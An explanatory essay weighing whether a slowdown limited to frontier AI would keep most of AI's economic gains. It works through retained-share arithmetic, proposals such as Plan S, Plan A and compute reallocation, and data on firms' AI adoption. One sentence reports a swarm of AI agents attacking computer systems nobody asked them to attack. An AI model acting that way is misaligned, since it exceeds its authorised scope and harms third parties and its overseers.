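# Whether slowing only frontier AI would keep most of AI's economic gains

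## What the claim says and how to measure it

A frontier slowdown is any policy that delays or stops the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) while leaving existing, smaller and specialised systems in use. People propose one mostly for safety reasons, but much of the argument depends on how much it would reduce economic output. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei did not want training to halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he gave AI's "great benefits" as one reason against a pause.

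The claim is that slowing only frontier AI would keep most of the economic gains AI would bring without a slowdown. The opposing view is that most of those gains would come from very fast growth, which needs AI that is both general and autonomous, so a slowdown would lose most of them.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building such AI, states the first position as "We may lose surprisingly little". Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by a research group that studies AI trends, gives the reasoning behind the second. Labour is probably the only major input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy, and AI that could replace people on most or all tasks would remove that limit.

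### Narrow, supervised and non-frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given date, and the training and research that would produce better ones. Non-frontier AI is all other AI, including older general models, smaller and cheaper ones, and narrow AI, which is any system built for one task or domain, such as predicting protein structures. A frontier model can become non-frontier within months if a better one comes out.

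Tool AI is AI that people direct and supervise, even if it is general or very capable. General autonomous AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most human work without human direction.

"Narrow", "supervised" and "non-frontier" describe different properties of an AI system. A program that bids in online auctions is narrow because it does nothing else, but it is not supervised, because nobody approves each bid. Keep The Future Human still counts such a program as a tool, which shows how loosely writers use that word. A lawyer who has the newest general model draft a contract and then checks every clause is using supervised AI that is neither narrow nor non-frontier. A two-year-old general model that fixes a company's software faults overnight, with nobody watching, is non-frontier but neither narrow nor supervised. Only one of the properties implies another. A narrow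 system always counts as non-frontier, however good it is at its one task, because the frontier consists of general models.

A frontier slowdown restricts only one of these properties. It would still allow autonomous agents that ran on older models, and it would hold back a more capable general model even if people supervised everything that model did. Evidence about one restriction is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world of autonomous agents with a "Tool World" where AI is both narrow and strictly assistive, so the gap between the two worlds is not the cost of a frontier slowdown alone.

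### A higher level or a higher growth rate

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is the same figure with the effect of price changes taken out. When the same labour and capital yield more, total factor productivity (TFP) has risen: it is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and growth models use it as their measure of technology. The growth of output is roughly a sum of three parts:

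output growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose capital earns 35 percent of income and grows by 2 percent a year, while labour grows by 0.5 percent and TFP by 0.8 percent. Output then grows by about 1.8 percent. In standard models, lasting growth in output per worker depends on TFP, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. AI that only helps workers raises TFP, but AI that replaces them outright would also increase the labour term, because firms could then add labour by buying computers. The opposing view depends heavily on that possibility.

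A new technology can raise the level of output once, or it can raise the rate at which output grows. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a one-time rise. As workplaces installed electric light, people worked better and had fewer accidents, and productivity grew faster than usual. Once every workplace had light bulbs, productivity kept that gain but went back to growing at its old rate.

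*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) forecasts the same pattern for generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images). It estimates that generative AI will make US GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to yearly growth is strongest in the early 2030s and then fades almost to nothing.

The difference between a one-time gain and faster growth is small at first and very large later. Suppose an economy is growing at 1.8 percent a year, and one technology permanently raises its output by 5 percent while another adds half a percentage point to its annual growth. After ten years, both have raised output by about the same amount. After fifty years, the first has still raised it by 5 percent, and the second by 28 percent.

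Baily and colleagues name two kinds of technology that have longer-lasting effects on growth. The electric dynamo is an example of the first. It led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts, and kept improving, so achievable productivity kept rising. The microscope, an example of the second, made research more efficient. They find that generative AI has characteristics of both kinds. The dynamo's effect lasted partly because the core technology kept improving. A frontier slowdown would delay or stop that improvement in general models, so the comparison is a difficulty for the claim that such a slowdown would keep most of AI's economic gains.

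Economists disagree about whether inventions that aid research, such as the microscope, have a lasting effect on productivity growth. Baily and colleagues say they yield a sustained increase. In the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a one-time increase in research input leaves the economy with more ideas, but in the long run the stock of ideas grows at the same percentage rate as before. On that view, giving every scientist a better assistant once would raise growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did. To keep growth higher, research input itself would have to keep growing faster than before.

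### The retained share

How much of AI's gain a slowdown keeps depends on three levels of output at the same date: output without AI, output under the slowdown, and output at full speed. The retained share is the part of the full-speed gain that survives:

retained share = (output under slowdown − output without AI) ÷ (output at full speed − output without AI)

"Most of the gains" then has a plain meaning, a retained share above one half.

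Consider a ten-year slowdown in an economy whose output today is 100. The economy would grow by 1.8 percent a year without AI and by 2.5 percent with only non-frontier AI. The table gives two cases for AI at full speed, one with annual growth of 2.8 percent and one with 10 percent.

| After ten years | Full speed means 2.8% growth | Full speed means 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output without AI | 119.5 | 119.5 |
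| Output under the slowdown | 128.0 | 128.0 |
| Output at full speed | 131.8 | 259.4 |
| AI's gain under the slowdown | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| AI's gain at full speed | 12.3 | 139.8 |
| Retained share | 69% | 6% |
| Share of total output kept | 97% | 49% |

The slowed economy is the same in both columns. Its people produce the same goods with the same AI and are 28 percent richer in total than they were at the start. The retained share falls from 69 to 6 percent only because the unslowed economy used for comparison is much larger. Using total output over all ten years instead of output in the last year gives almost the same shares, 69 and 7 percent.

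The bottom row shows how much of total output would remain, not how much of AI's gain, and writers often switch between the two measures. The first case keeps 97 percent of total output but loses almost a third of AI's gain, while the second keeps half of total output but loses 94 percent of the gain. Total output is the better measure of how well off people would be, but it can't be used to test a claim about AI's gains, because most of it would exist without any AI.

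The growth rates are illustrative, but the 1.8 percent matches the average for 2027 to 2036 projected in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). This is not strictly a path without AI, since CBO already includes some extra productivity from the spread of generative AI. That extra is 0.1 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, according to *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, by the think tank Third Way. Lowering the baseline to 1.7 percent would raise the retained share in the first case only from 69 to 72 percent.

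The 2.5 percent is the median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The respondents expected considerable progress in AI, so the figure is probably too high for non-frontier AI alone.

With these numbers, the retained share stays above one half only if full-speed growth is below about 3.2 percent. Economists in the same survey forecast growth of 3.5 percent if AI came to surpass people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, which would put the retained share at 39 percent. The claim can therefore be false even when growth is far below transformative levels, meaning several times the roughly 2 percent a year usual in rich countries.

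Korinek and colleagues also measure AI's effect against a hypothetical economy without AI. In their three scenarios, AI raises US GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent, which shows how uncertain the full-speed gain is. They do not model a slowdown, but if a slowed economy gained 1.6 percent, it would keep about a fifth of a full-speed gain of 8.3 percent, or a twentieth of a gain of 32 percent.

GDP misses some of what people want from AI. Korinek and colleagues point out that it largely excludes AI's use in unpaid household work, and it also excludes most of the value of a longer life. The second omission matters because even Keep The Future Human's essay concedes that cures would take longer without AGI. The retained share also leaves out any disaster that a slowdown would prevent, because the formula's full-speed output assumes that nothing goes badly wrong.

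### What has to be true

For the retained share to be high, non-frontier AI must add a lot, and full-speed development must not add much more. That comes down to four premises:

- Existing AI has large unused capability, meaning things that models can already do but that firms and people have not yet put to use. Without it, growth under a slowdown would soon fade.
- Narrow systems can supply much of the rest, for instance in science and medicine, where people hope for some of AI's largest benefits.
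- The newest general models add little economic value over older ones. This would be false if small gains in reliability opened up large new areas of work.
- The faster growth that general autonomous AI might bring is small, doubtful or merely postponed.

Gains from unused capability or from narrow systems can partly make up for a shortfall in the other, but the claim fails if both add less to growth than expected. For example, if non-frontier AI raised growth only from 1.8 to 1.9 percent, and full-speed AI development would have raised it to 2.8 percent, the retained share would be about 10 percent.

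If the premise about general autonomous AI fails, that is much harder to make up for. If full speed meant 10 percent growth, the slowed economy would have to grow 6.6 percent a year to keep half of the gain, which is far above the usual rate in a rich country.

For the claim to hold, very fast growth must be very unlikely, not just doubtful. Suppose full speed has a one in ten chance of bringing 10 percent growth and otherwise brings 2.8 percent. The expected gain at full speed is then about 25, against 8.5 under the slowdown, and the retained share drops from 69 to 34 percent. The share falls below one half once the chance of 10 percent growth passes about 4 percent. Epoch AI defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year or more and puts the odds of that happening this century at slightly better than even. This arithmetic treats an extra dollar as worth the same to rich people as to poor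 ones. If additional income matters less as people get richer, the fast path deserves less weight and the retained share would fall less steeply.

The retained share also depends on when it is measured and how long the slowdown lasts. If full speed means 10 percent growth and the slowdown is permanent, the retained share is 7 percent after five years, 6 percent after ten and 4 percent after twenty. If the slowdown ends after five years and growth jumps straight to 10 percent, the share is 45 percent after ten years and 62 percent after twenty. The immediate jump is an optimistic assumption, and a slower recovery would lower both figures. If AI instead raises the level of output once, as in Arnon's forecast, an economy that starts late can eventually reach the same level, and it permanently loses only the extra output it would have produced in the meantime.

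## What each proposal would stop and what it would leave in use

The share of AI's economic gains that a slowdown would keep depends first on which AI stays in use, and proposals that sound alike differ greatly on that. Some would stop AI before it becomes both general and autonomous. Others would slow research but set no limit on what it may produce. The plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, would let AI match the best human experts in every field before pausing.

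### Stopping before AI is both general and autonomous

The phrase "We may lose surprisingly little" comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose essay Keep The Future Human (2025) sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning how capable a system is. Systems that are strong in only one of them worry him least. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, is very capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre would allow them under careful management. He would ban AI that has all three, which includes general autonomous AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people in every field.

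Aguirre's proposal would leave a great deal in use: narrow systems, general models that answer questions but do not act, general systems that are no better than people, and combinations of AI and ordinary software that people can monitor. He would also cap compute. He suggests that a developer with a fixed amount of compute might use half of it for a general model and the other half to make that model superhuman in a few fields. He expects companies to respond to the caps by making small systems better and more specialised, and he thinks the AI industry would still be enormous and need huge numbers of chips.

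The ban's boundary is unclear. Aguirre admits that work on any one of the properties tends to strengthen the others, and that it may be easy to turn a very general and capable system into an autonomous one. When a tool does act on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, with a stated probability of failure and evidence for that figure.

That requirement goes further than a frontier slowdown, because it would also cover agents running on older models. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre described close human involvement as "the character of most current AI systems", but by September 2026 Amodei was writing about a swarm of agents at OpenAI that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. If governments applied Aguirre's standard now, companies might have to withdraw some agents that their customers already use. The economic loss would then include those agents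 as well as the future models that nobody built.

Aguirre expects a small loss, for reasons that match the premises about unused capability and narrow systems. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at the AI company DeepMind. Webb thought that models the size of GPT-4, refined but not made larger, could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". GPT-4 came out in 2023, so a freeze today would start from much better models than those Webb had in mind. In science, Aguirre would give researchers powerful tools instead of replacing them. He calls the longer wait for cures "a real cost", but he thinks any benefit that only AGI can bring is worth waiting for.

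None of this is an estimate of output. Aguirre gives no growth rate for an economy with or without AGI, and a footnote in Keep The Future Human makes his claim harder to defend. It cites modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automating more parts of people's jobs raises both productivity and wages up to a point, after which wages collapse while productivity keeps rising. Aguirre concludes that stopping short of AGI gives people "the productivity without the vanished human wages". In that model, however, some of the productivity comes only after the point where he would stop. Most workers might still prefer the smaller economy, because they would keep their earnings. That is a serious argument for the policy, but it concerns who receives AI's gains, while the retained share measures only how large they are. Even without AGI, though, Aguirre expects "huge labor displacement"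 over a period of years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes an international agreement called Plan S. The AI Futures Project uses the same name for one of the options it compares with its own recommendation, Plan A. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises that option as a halt to progress in frontier capabilities for at least a few years, and possibly indefinitely. In a discussion of its scenario, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

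A halt of this kind would let autonomous agents keep running on existing models, whereas Aguirre would first ask for a guarantee. Plan S is therefore the closest of the proposals to a pure frontier slowdown, and it depends more than the others on unused capability. Webb's forecast does not quite fit Plan S, because Webb assumed that developers would keep refining models of the same size, and a strict halt on capability would rule out some of that refinement.

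Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, guessed in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI frozen at its July 2026 capabilities would still transform society about as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. That would be a large gain, but rich economies adopted the internet without transformative growth. An internet-sized gain could make up most of AI's economic benefits only if growth without a freeze were also modest.

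### Slowing research while the newest models stay in use

Amodei's proposals set no upper limit on capability. He wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are AI's benefits, the need to prevent authoritarian states from building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align their models (make their goals and behaviour match what people want) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm it. His September plan has three steps. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline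 for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI.

Under this plan, every existing model stays in use and better ones still arrive, but later. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two would be valuable for safety. He expects the economic sacrifice to be small, at least for the companies, and says they could coordinate their pacing without losing "commercial advantage".

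Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. That is true of how both essays open, though Amodei refers readers to earlier writing where he discusses the benefits at length. These are hopes for AI that is still improving, so they don't support the idea that non-frontier AI would be enough. If Amodei is right, a short delay would postpone most of AI's gains and a permanent halt would lose them.

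Amodei's essays don't specify how a company would slow down. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They point out that any plan that slows AI development must either reduce something it needs, such as compute or labour, or require safeguards that make developers use those things less efficiently. Under their plan, each AI company would publish how it divides its compute among uses, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would then move compute from research on new capabilities to other work.

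In the plan's example company, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute before the change and serving customers takes 19 percent. Afterwards, capabilities research takes 19 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent. The share for classifiers that check for misuse rises from 4 to 11 percent, as does the share for research that adds little to capabilities, such as some safety work. The remaining 7 percent or so is idle in both cases.

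This proposal would shift the resources that researchers no longer use to AI's customers, who would have 2.7 times as much compute as before. Most other ways of slowing research would waste those resources or leave them for other industries. Firms could use the extra compute to run more copies of the newest models or let each copy work longer on a problem, probably at a lower price. For a while, output could even be higher than it would be without the slowdown.

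The boost would be much less than 2.7-fold, because customers presumably pay for their most valuable uses already. Total compute might also shrink, since AI companies buy chips partly to build better models and might buy fewer if a cap made that harder. In the example, customers would still have more compute than before as long as the company's total stayed above 37 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

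Larsen and Dean define capabilities research as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Improving training data to make an existing model more reliable for accountants, for example, might count against the cap. If it did, firms would have more compute for running AI but would wait longer for versions that suited their work.

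Kokotajlo favours a similar rule, with 80 percent of compute for customers and 20 percent for research. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said it would be far better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and "saved their own job for last". He thinks they are now doing the opposite. On this view, a frontier slowdown would change the order in which AI's gains arrive, bringing some of them to the wider economy sooner.

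Larsen and Dean do not expect their plan to be enough. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, and they say governments should use that time to adopt a more lasting policy, such as Plan S or Plan A.

### Plan A and its very fast growth

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's main recommendation, and in its scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project predicts that the effects it describes, including the economic ones, would follow if governments adopted the plan, but it does not predict that they will adopt it.

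In the timeline Hamamoto sets out, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and companies stop all new training runs but keep running the models they have. Training resumes in 2030 under rules that open almost all AI research to public view, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. By 2035 AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field. Capabilities then stop rising for about five years while researchers work on alignment, and in 2040 a careful advance towards superintelligence begins.

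The economy does not slow down by ordinary standards. In Rodriguez and Cox's version, GDP is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Governments then hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable compute permits. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs.

Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October 2026, gives lower figures for growth and higher ones for employment. Real GDP grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and the employment rate falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. The AI Futures Project kept revising its material until late September, which probably explains the difference. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the project's announcement, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year on average. All of these growth rates are well above the 30 percent a year that Epoch AI calls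 explosive.

The growth comes from AI that does people's work. Hamamoto reports that AI and robots do about 20 percent of all labour by economic value in 2032 and about 85 percent in 2035. A passage quoted in Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* describes 60 million AI agents running at 20 times human speed, which is equivalent to 1.2 billion people who never sleep. Kokotajlo describes the AI of the mid-2030s as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. In the growth equation, labour is no longer the input that lags behind the rest of the economy.

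Plan A lets AI get this far mainly for safety reasons. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably not be long enough for human researchers alone to work out how to align a superintelligence. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, he said, the work could plausibly take a few years. AI systems that can do that research can also do most other jobs, so the rest of the economy could use them too.

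Plan A is a frontier slowdown because it delays more capable AI by ten years, but it permits general autonomous AI for much of that time, and nearly all of its growth depends on that permission. It therefore isn't evidence that tools alone would keep most of AI's economic gains. Suppose world output grows 200-fold in ten years under Plan A, while an economy with only non-frontier AI grows by 2.5 percent a year. Measured against 1.8 percent annual growth without AI, the second economy would have less than a thousandth of Plan A's gain. Even if non-frontier AI somehow produced 10 percent annual growth, that economy would have less than 1 percent of Plan A's gain.

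Kokotajlo expects a freeze at 2026 capabilities to bring gains something like those of another internet over 20 years, and Plan A to bring growth of 85 percent a year within about three years of its start. Both policies slow the frontier, so nearly all of the difference must come from AI that Plan A would allow and a freeze would not.

Plan A might not keep most of the gains from full-speed development. According to the footnote about 200-fold growth under Plan A, output would grow more without the limits on AI and robots. When an economy can double in a year, even a short delay greatly reduces output at any given date. If full speed brought 400-fold growth over the decade, just one more doubling, Plan A would keep about half of the gains, though people would still be far richer than anyone is now.

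The AI Futures Project expects an unrestricted race to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so it would not accept full speed as a fair comparison. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people must avoid AI's risks if they want to benefit from the growth. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. Aguirre's proposal and Plan S give up much more growth than Plan A, partly because they would not let AI become as capable while that danger remains.

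The growth figures come from the AI Futures Project's own economic model. Hamamoto notes that the project's staff are uncertain about the numbers but confident that AI would transform the economy. The economics drew more criticism than any other part of the scenario. If AI at the level of top experts added much less to growth than the model assumes, Plan A would be less lucrative, and full-speed development probably would be too. Aguirre's claim would then be easier to defend.

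The figures also depend on how much compute the plan allows. Plan A holds back new algorithms and lets the supply of chips grow very quickly. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter preferred to severely restrict compute and let algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Restricting compute would leave far fewer chips to run AI workers on, so growth would probably be much slower than under Plan A, even if the best model at each date were just as capable.

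The table sets out the five proposals.

| Proposal | What it stops | What stays in use | For how long | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep The Future Human | AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once | Narrow systems, supervised general models, and agents with guaranteed limits | Until developers can build AGI safely | Aguirre: "We may lose surprisingly little", though cures take longer |
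| Plan S (MIRI) | Any rise in frontier capabilities | Models that already exist, including autonomous agents | At least a few years, possibly indefinitely | Kokotajlo, who recommends Plan A, expects a freeze to bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | All new training in 2029, then any rise above top-expert level from 2035 | General autonomous AI up to the level of top human experts | Superintelligence moves from 2030 to 2040 | GDP growth of 50 to 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, with few people in paid work later |
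| Compute reallocation (Larsen and Dean) | Most of the compute for capabilities research | All existing models, with more compute for customers, and new models at a slower pace | About a year of delay | Customers' share of compute rises from 19 to 51 percent |
| Pacing (Amodei) | The fastest progress, including full recursive self-improvement | All existing models, and new ones at a slower pace | Perhaps an extra year or two | Much faster growth and cures for most major diseases as AI keeps improving |

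## How much growth existing AI could still deliver

Under a strict halt such as Plan S, any further growth from general models would have to come from people making better use of the ones they already had. Estimates of what that better use would be worth differ more than tenfold, mainly because economists disagree about how widely firms will use AI and how much it saves them when they do.

### Why output lags behind capability

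A firm that buys access to a capable model becomes more productive only after it finds out which jobs the model does well, connects the model to its records, trains staff, and decides who checks the results. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, wrote in a column quoted by Fortune that gains from any technology require "organizational adjustment, a range of complementary investments, and improvements in worker skills".

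Electricity is the usual historical example. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories, and the large rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to factory design. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so owners packed the machines around the shaft in buildings of several storeys. Many first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft, which gained them little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. Often they did this only when an old factory needed replacing.

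This history only partly supports the premise about unused capability. Much of the gain came from reorganising factories, decades after the invention. But motors also improved and power became cheaper over the same period, so nobody knows how much factories would have gained from the electrical technology of 1882 or 1900 alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as electricity, computing and the internet, which all took decades. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they list the obstacles: companies must develop useful products, train workers and change how they are organised, and societies must settle the laws and norms for using AI. They think even AGI would face the same delays.

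If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly through the economy, it is easier to defend the claim that a frontier slowdown keeps most of the gains. Existing models would have decades of diffusion ahead of them, and the extra gains from better models would also arrive slowly, so an economy with slower frontier AI would take a long time to fall far behind. But the same argument implies that AI's gains would be modest with or without a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth averaged less than 3 percent even during the Industrial Revolution.

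Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, was more optimistic about existing models. In a post quoted in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), he wrote that even if AI development stopped at the level of o3 and Gemini 2.5, the newest models from OpenAI and Google at the time, there would still be "a decade of major changes across entire professions & industries" while people worked out how to use them. Michael Webb had made a similar prediction about GPT-4, but over a longer period. Developers released better models soon after each prediction, so nobody could test either one.

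Mollick predicted changes in how people work, which need not mean fast growth. According to AEI, a think tank, most forecasts by banks and consultants treat AI as a technology like the steam engine or the internet and do not assume AGI, and the optimistic ones imply GDP growth of about 3 percent a year.

By September 2026, the gap between what models could do and what people did with them was also affecting AI companies. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that models have improved so quickly that they have created several "overhangs", including one in capability. He thinks Amodei's call to slow down is sincere, but adds that a slowdown would conveniently give AI companies time to reduce these overhangs.

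Some of the unused capability depends on a model's harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions. Thompson built one with the help of AI, and he quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that Microsoft runs models from several companies in the same harness. Under most forms of frontier slowdown, firms could keep improving this software, so a model could become more useful without further training.

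### How much firms use AI in 2026

In the US Census Bureau's survey, the broadest on AI use, the share of US businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then started asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is higher among large firms, with Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculating an average of 40.7 percent for businesses with at least 250 employees.

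Other measures give much higher figures because they cover different firms and count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. Of the US businesses whose payments the finance company Ramp can observe, 55.9 percent paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI somewhere, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but this figure appears to rest on Ramp's sample and, if so, is probably too high.

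A business can count as an AI user while using it very little. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok cites a similar Census Bureau finding that 95.7 percent of businesses in the winter of 2025–26 said AI had not changed their total employment.

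These answers fit the idea that firms have barely begun to use what models can do. But they would look the same if AI weren't worth much to most firms, so adoption figures alone aren't enough to show which explanation is right. National statistics may have started to show an effect. A March 2026 update to Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* interprets a large upward revision to the aggregate data as a sign of productivity gains from AI.

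The executives expect more from the next three years. On average, they told Yotzov and colleagues that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. The output figure is about 0.27 percentage points of growth a year. The earlier example of an economy with only non-frontier AI assumed well over twice as much, 0.7 points, even though the executives were presumably counting on better models.

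### From time saved on tasks to national output

Economists often estimate AI's effect by starting with individual tasks. If AI makes a task cheaper, the economy gains in proportion to how much it spends on that task. Adding up the gains over all human work gives a simple formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × adoption × cost saving per task × labour's share of output

Here each task counts in proportion to its share of labour costs, and adoption is the fraction of affected tasks for which firms use AI. The last term accounts for labour being only one of the economy's costs.

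Acemoglu published an early and low estimate in 2024. He took it that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work and that firms would find it profitable to use on 23 percent of that within ten years. Multiplied together, these give the 4.6 percent of tasks that Fortune reports. He put the saving in labour costs at about 27 percent, and labour's share is a little over half, say 57 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

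TFP would therefore be about 0.7 percent higher after ten years, which adds only 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

Anthropic reached a far higher figure in November 2025. It had its AI model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken people without AI. The average time saving was about 80 percent. Scaled up to the whole economy, this implied that the models available then could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade.

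After ten years, output per hour would be about 19 percent higher than without AI, so the same output would take 16 percent less work. With a saving of 80 percent per task, that requires firms to use AI on about a fifth of all work:

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

On the same basis, before adjusting for labour's share, Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of 1.2 percent of all work. That is a thirteenth as much, even though he also started with about a fifth of all work. He expected firms to use AI on only 23 percent of the work it could affect, which accounts for a factor of just over four. His lower estimate of the saving per task accounts for the remaining factor of three.

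Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His adoption rate came from research on computer vision, and his cost saving came from experiments with early chatbots and similar tools. Anthropic's estimate is probably too high. It did not allow for slow adoption, and it left out the time people spend outside the conversation, such as checking Claude's work. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at.

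Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that most studies find AI raises productivity on a task by 15 to 50 percent, which is equivalent to saving 13 to 33 percent of the time. If firms used AI on a fifth of all work and saved a third of the time, output per hour would rise by about 7 percent over the decade. This matches the example of an economy growing at 2.5 percent with only non-frontier AI. The example therefore requires firms to adopt AI across that entire fifth of work within ten years, with time savings at the top of the usual range.

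The table shows the retained share that each estimate would imply. As in the earlier example, output starts at 100 and would grow by 1.8 percent a year without AI.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Points added to growth each year | AI's gain after ten years | Retained share is above half if full-speed growth is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 inputs | 0.07 | 0.8 | 1.9% |
| Executives' expected output, continued for ten years | 0.27 | 3.2 | 2.3% |
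| A third of the time saved on a fifth of all work | 0.7 | 8.5 | 3.2% |
| Optimistic forecasts without AGI | 1.2 | 14.9 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's November 2025 estimate | 1.8 | 22.9 | 5.2% |

The table assumes existing models alone could deliver every estimate, which is generous to the executives' figure and the optimistic forecasts. Even so, only the estimates in the last two rows would amount to most of the gains if full-speed AI development meant growth of 3.5 percent, the surveyed economists' forecast for very capable AI, and none would come close if it meant 10 percent.

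### How task gains shrink before they reach output

The task formula assumes that time saved on one task becomes useful output elsewhere. Software is the best place to check this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records at every stage of their work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

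One study compared three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a supervised agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works on a whole task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of code changes, by about 40 percent. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

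Much less of this reached users. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases, or finished versions of a program, rose by 30 percent. The release figure does not cover autonomous agents because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains. People still have to review changes, fit them together and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They built a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, and fitted it to the data on autocomplete. In the fitted model, somewhat more than tripling the amount of code, as autocomplete did, raises releases by 9 percent, close to the 10 percent they measured. Even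 an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent. For larger gains, AI has to help at the later stages too, as agents already do to some extent.

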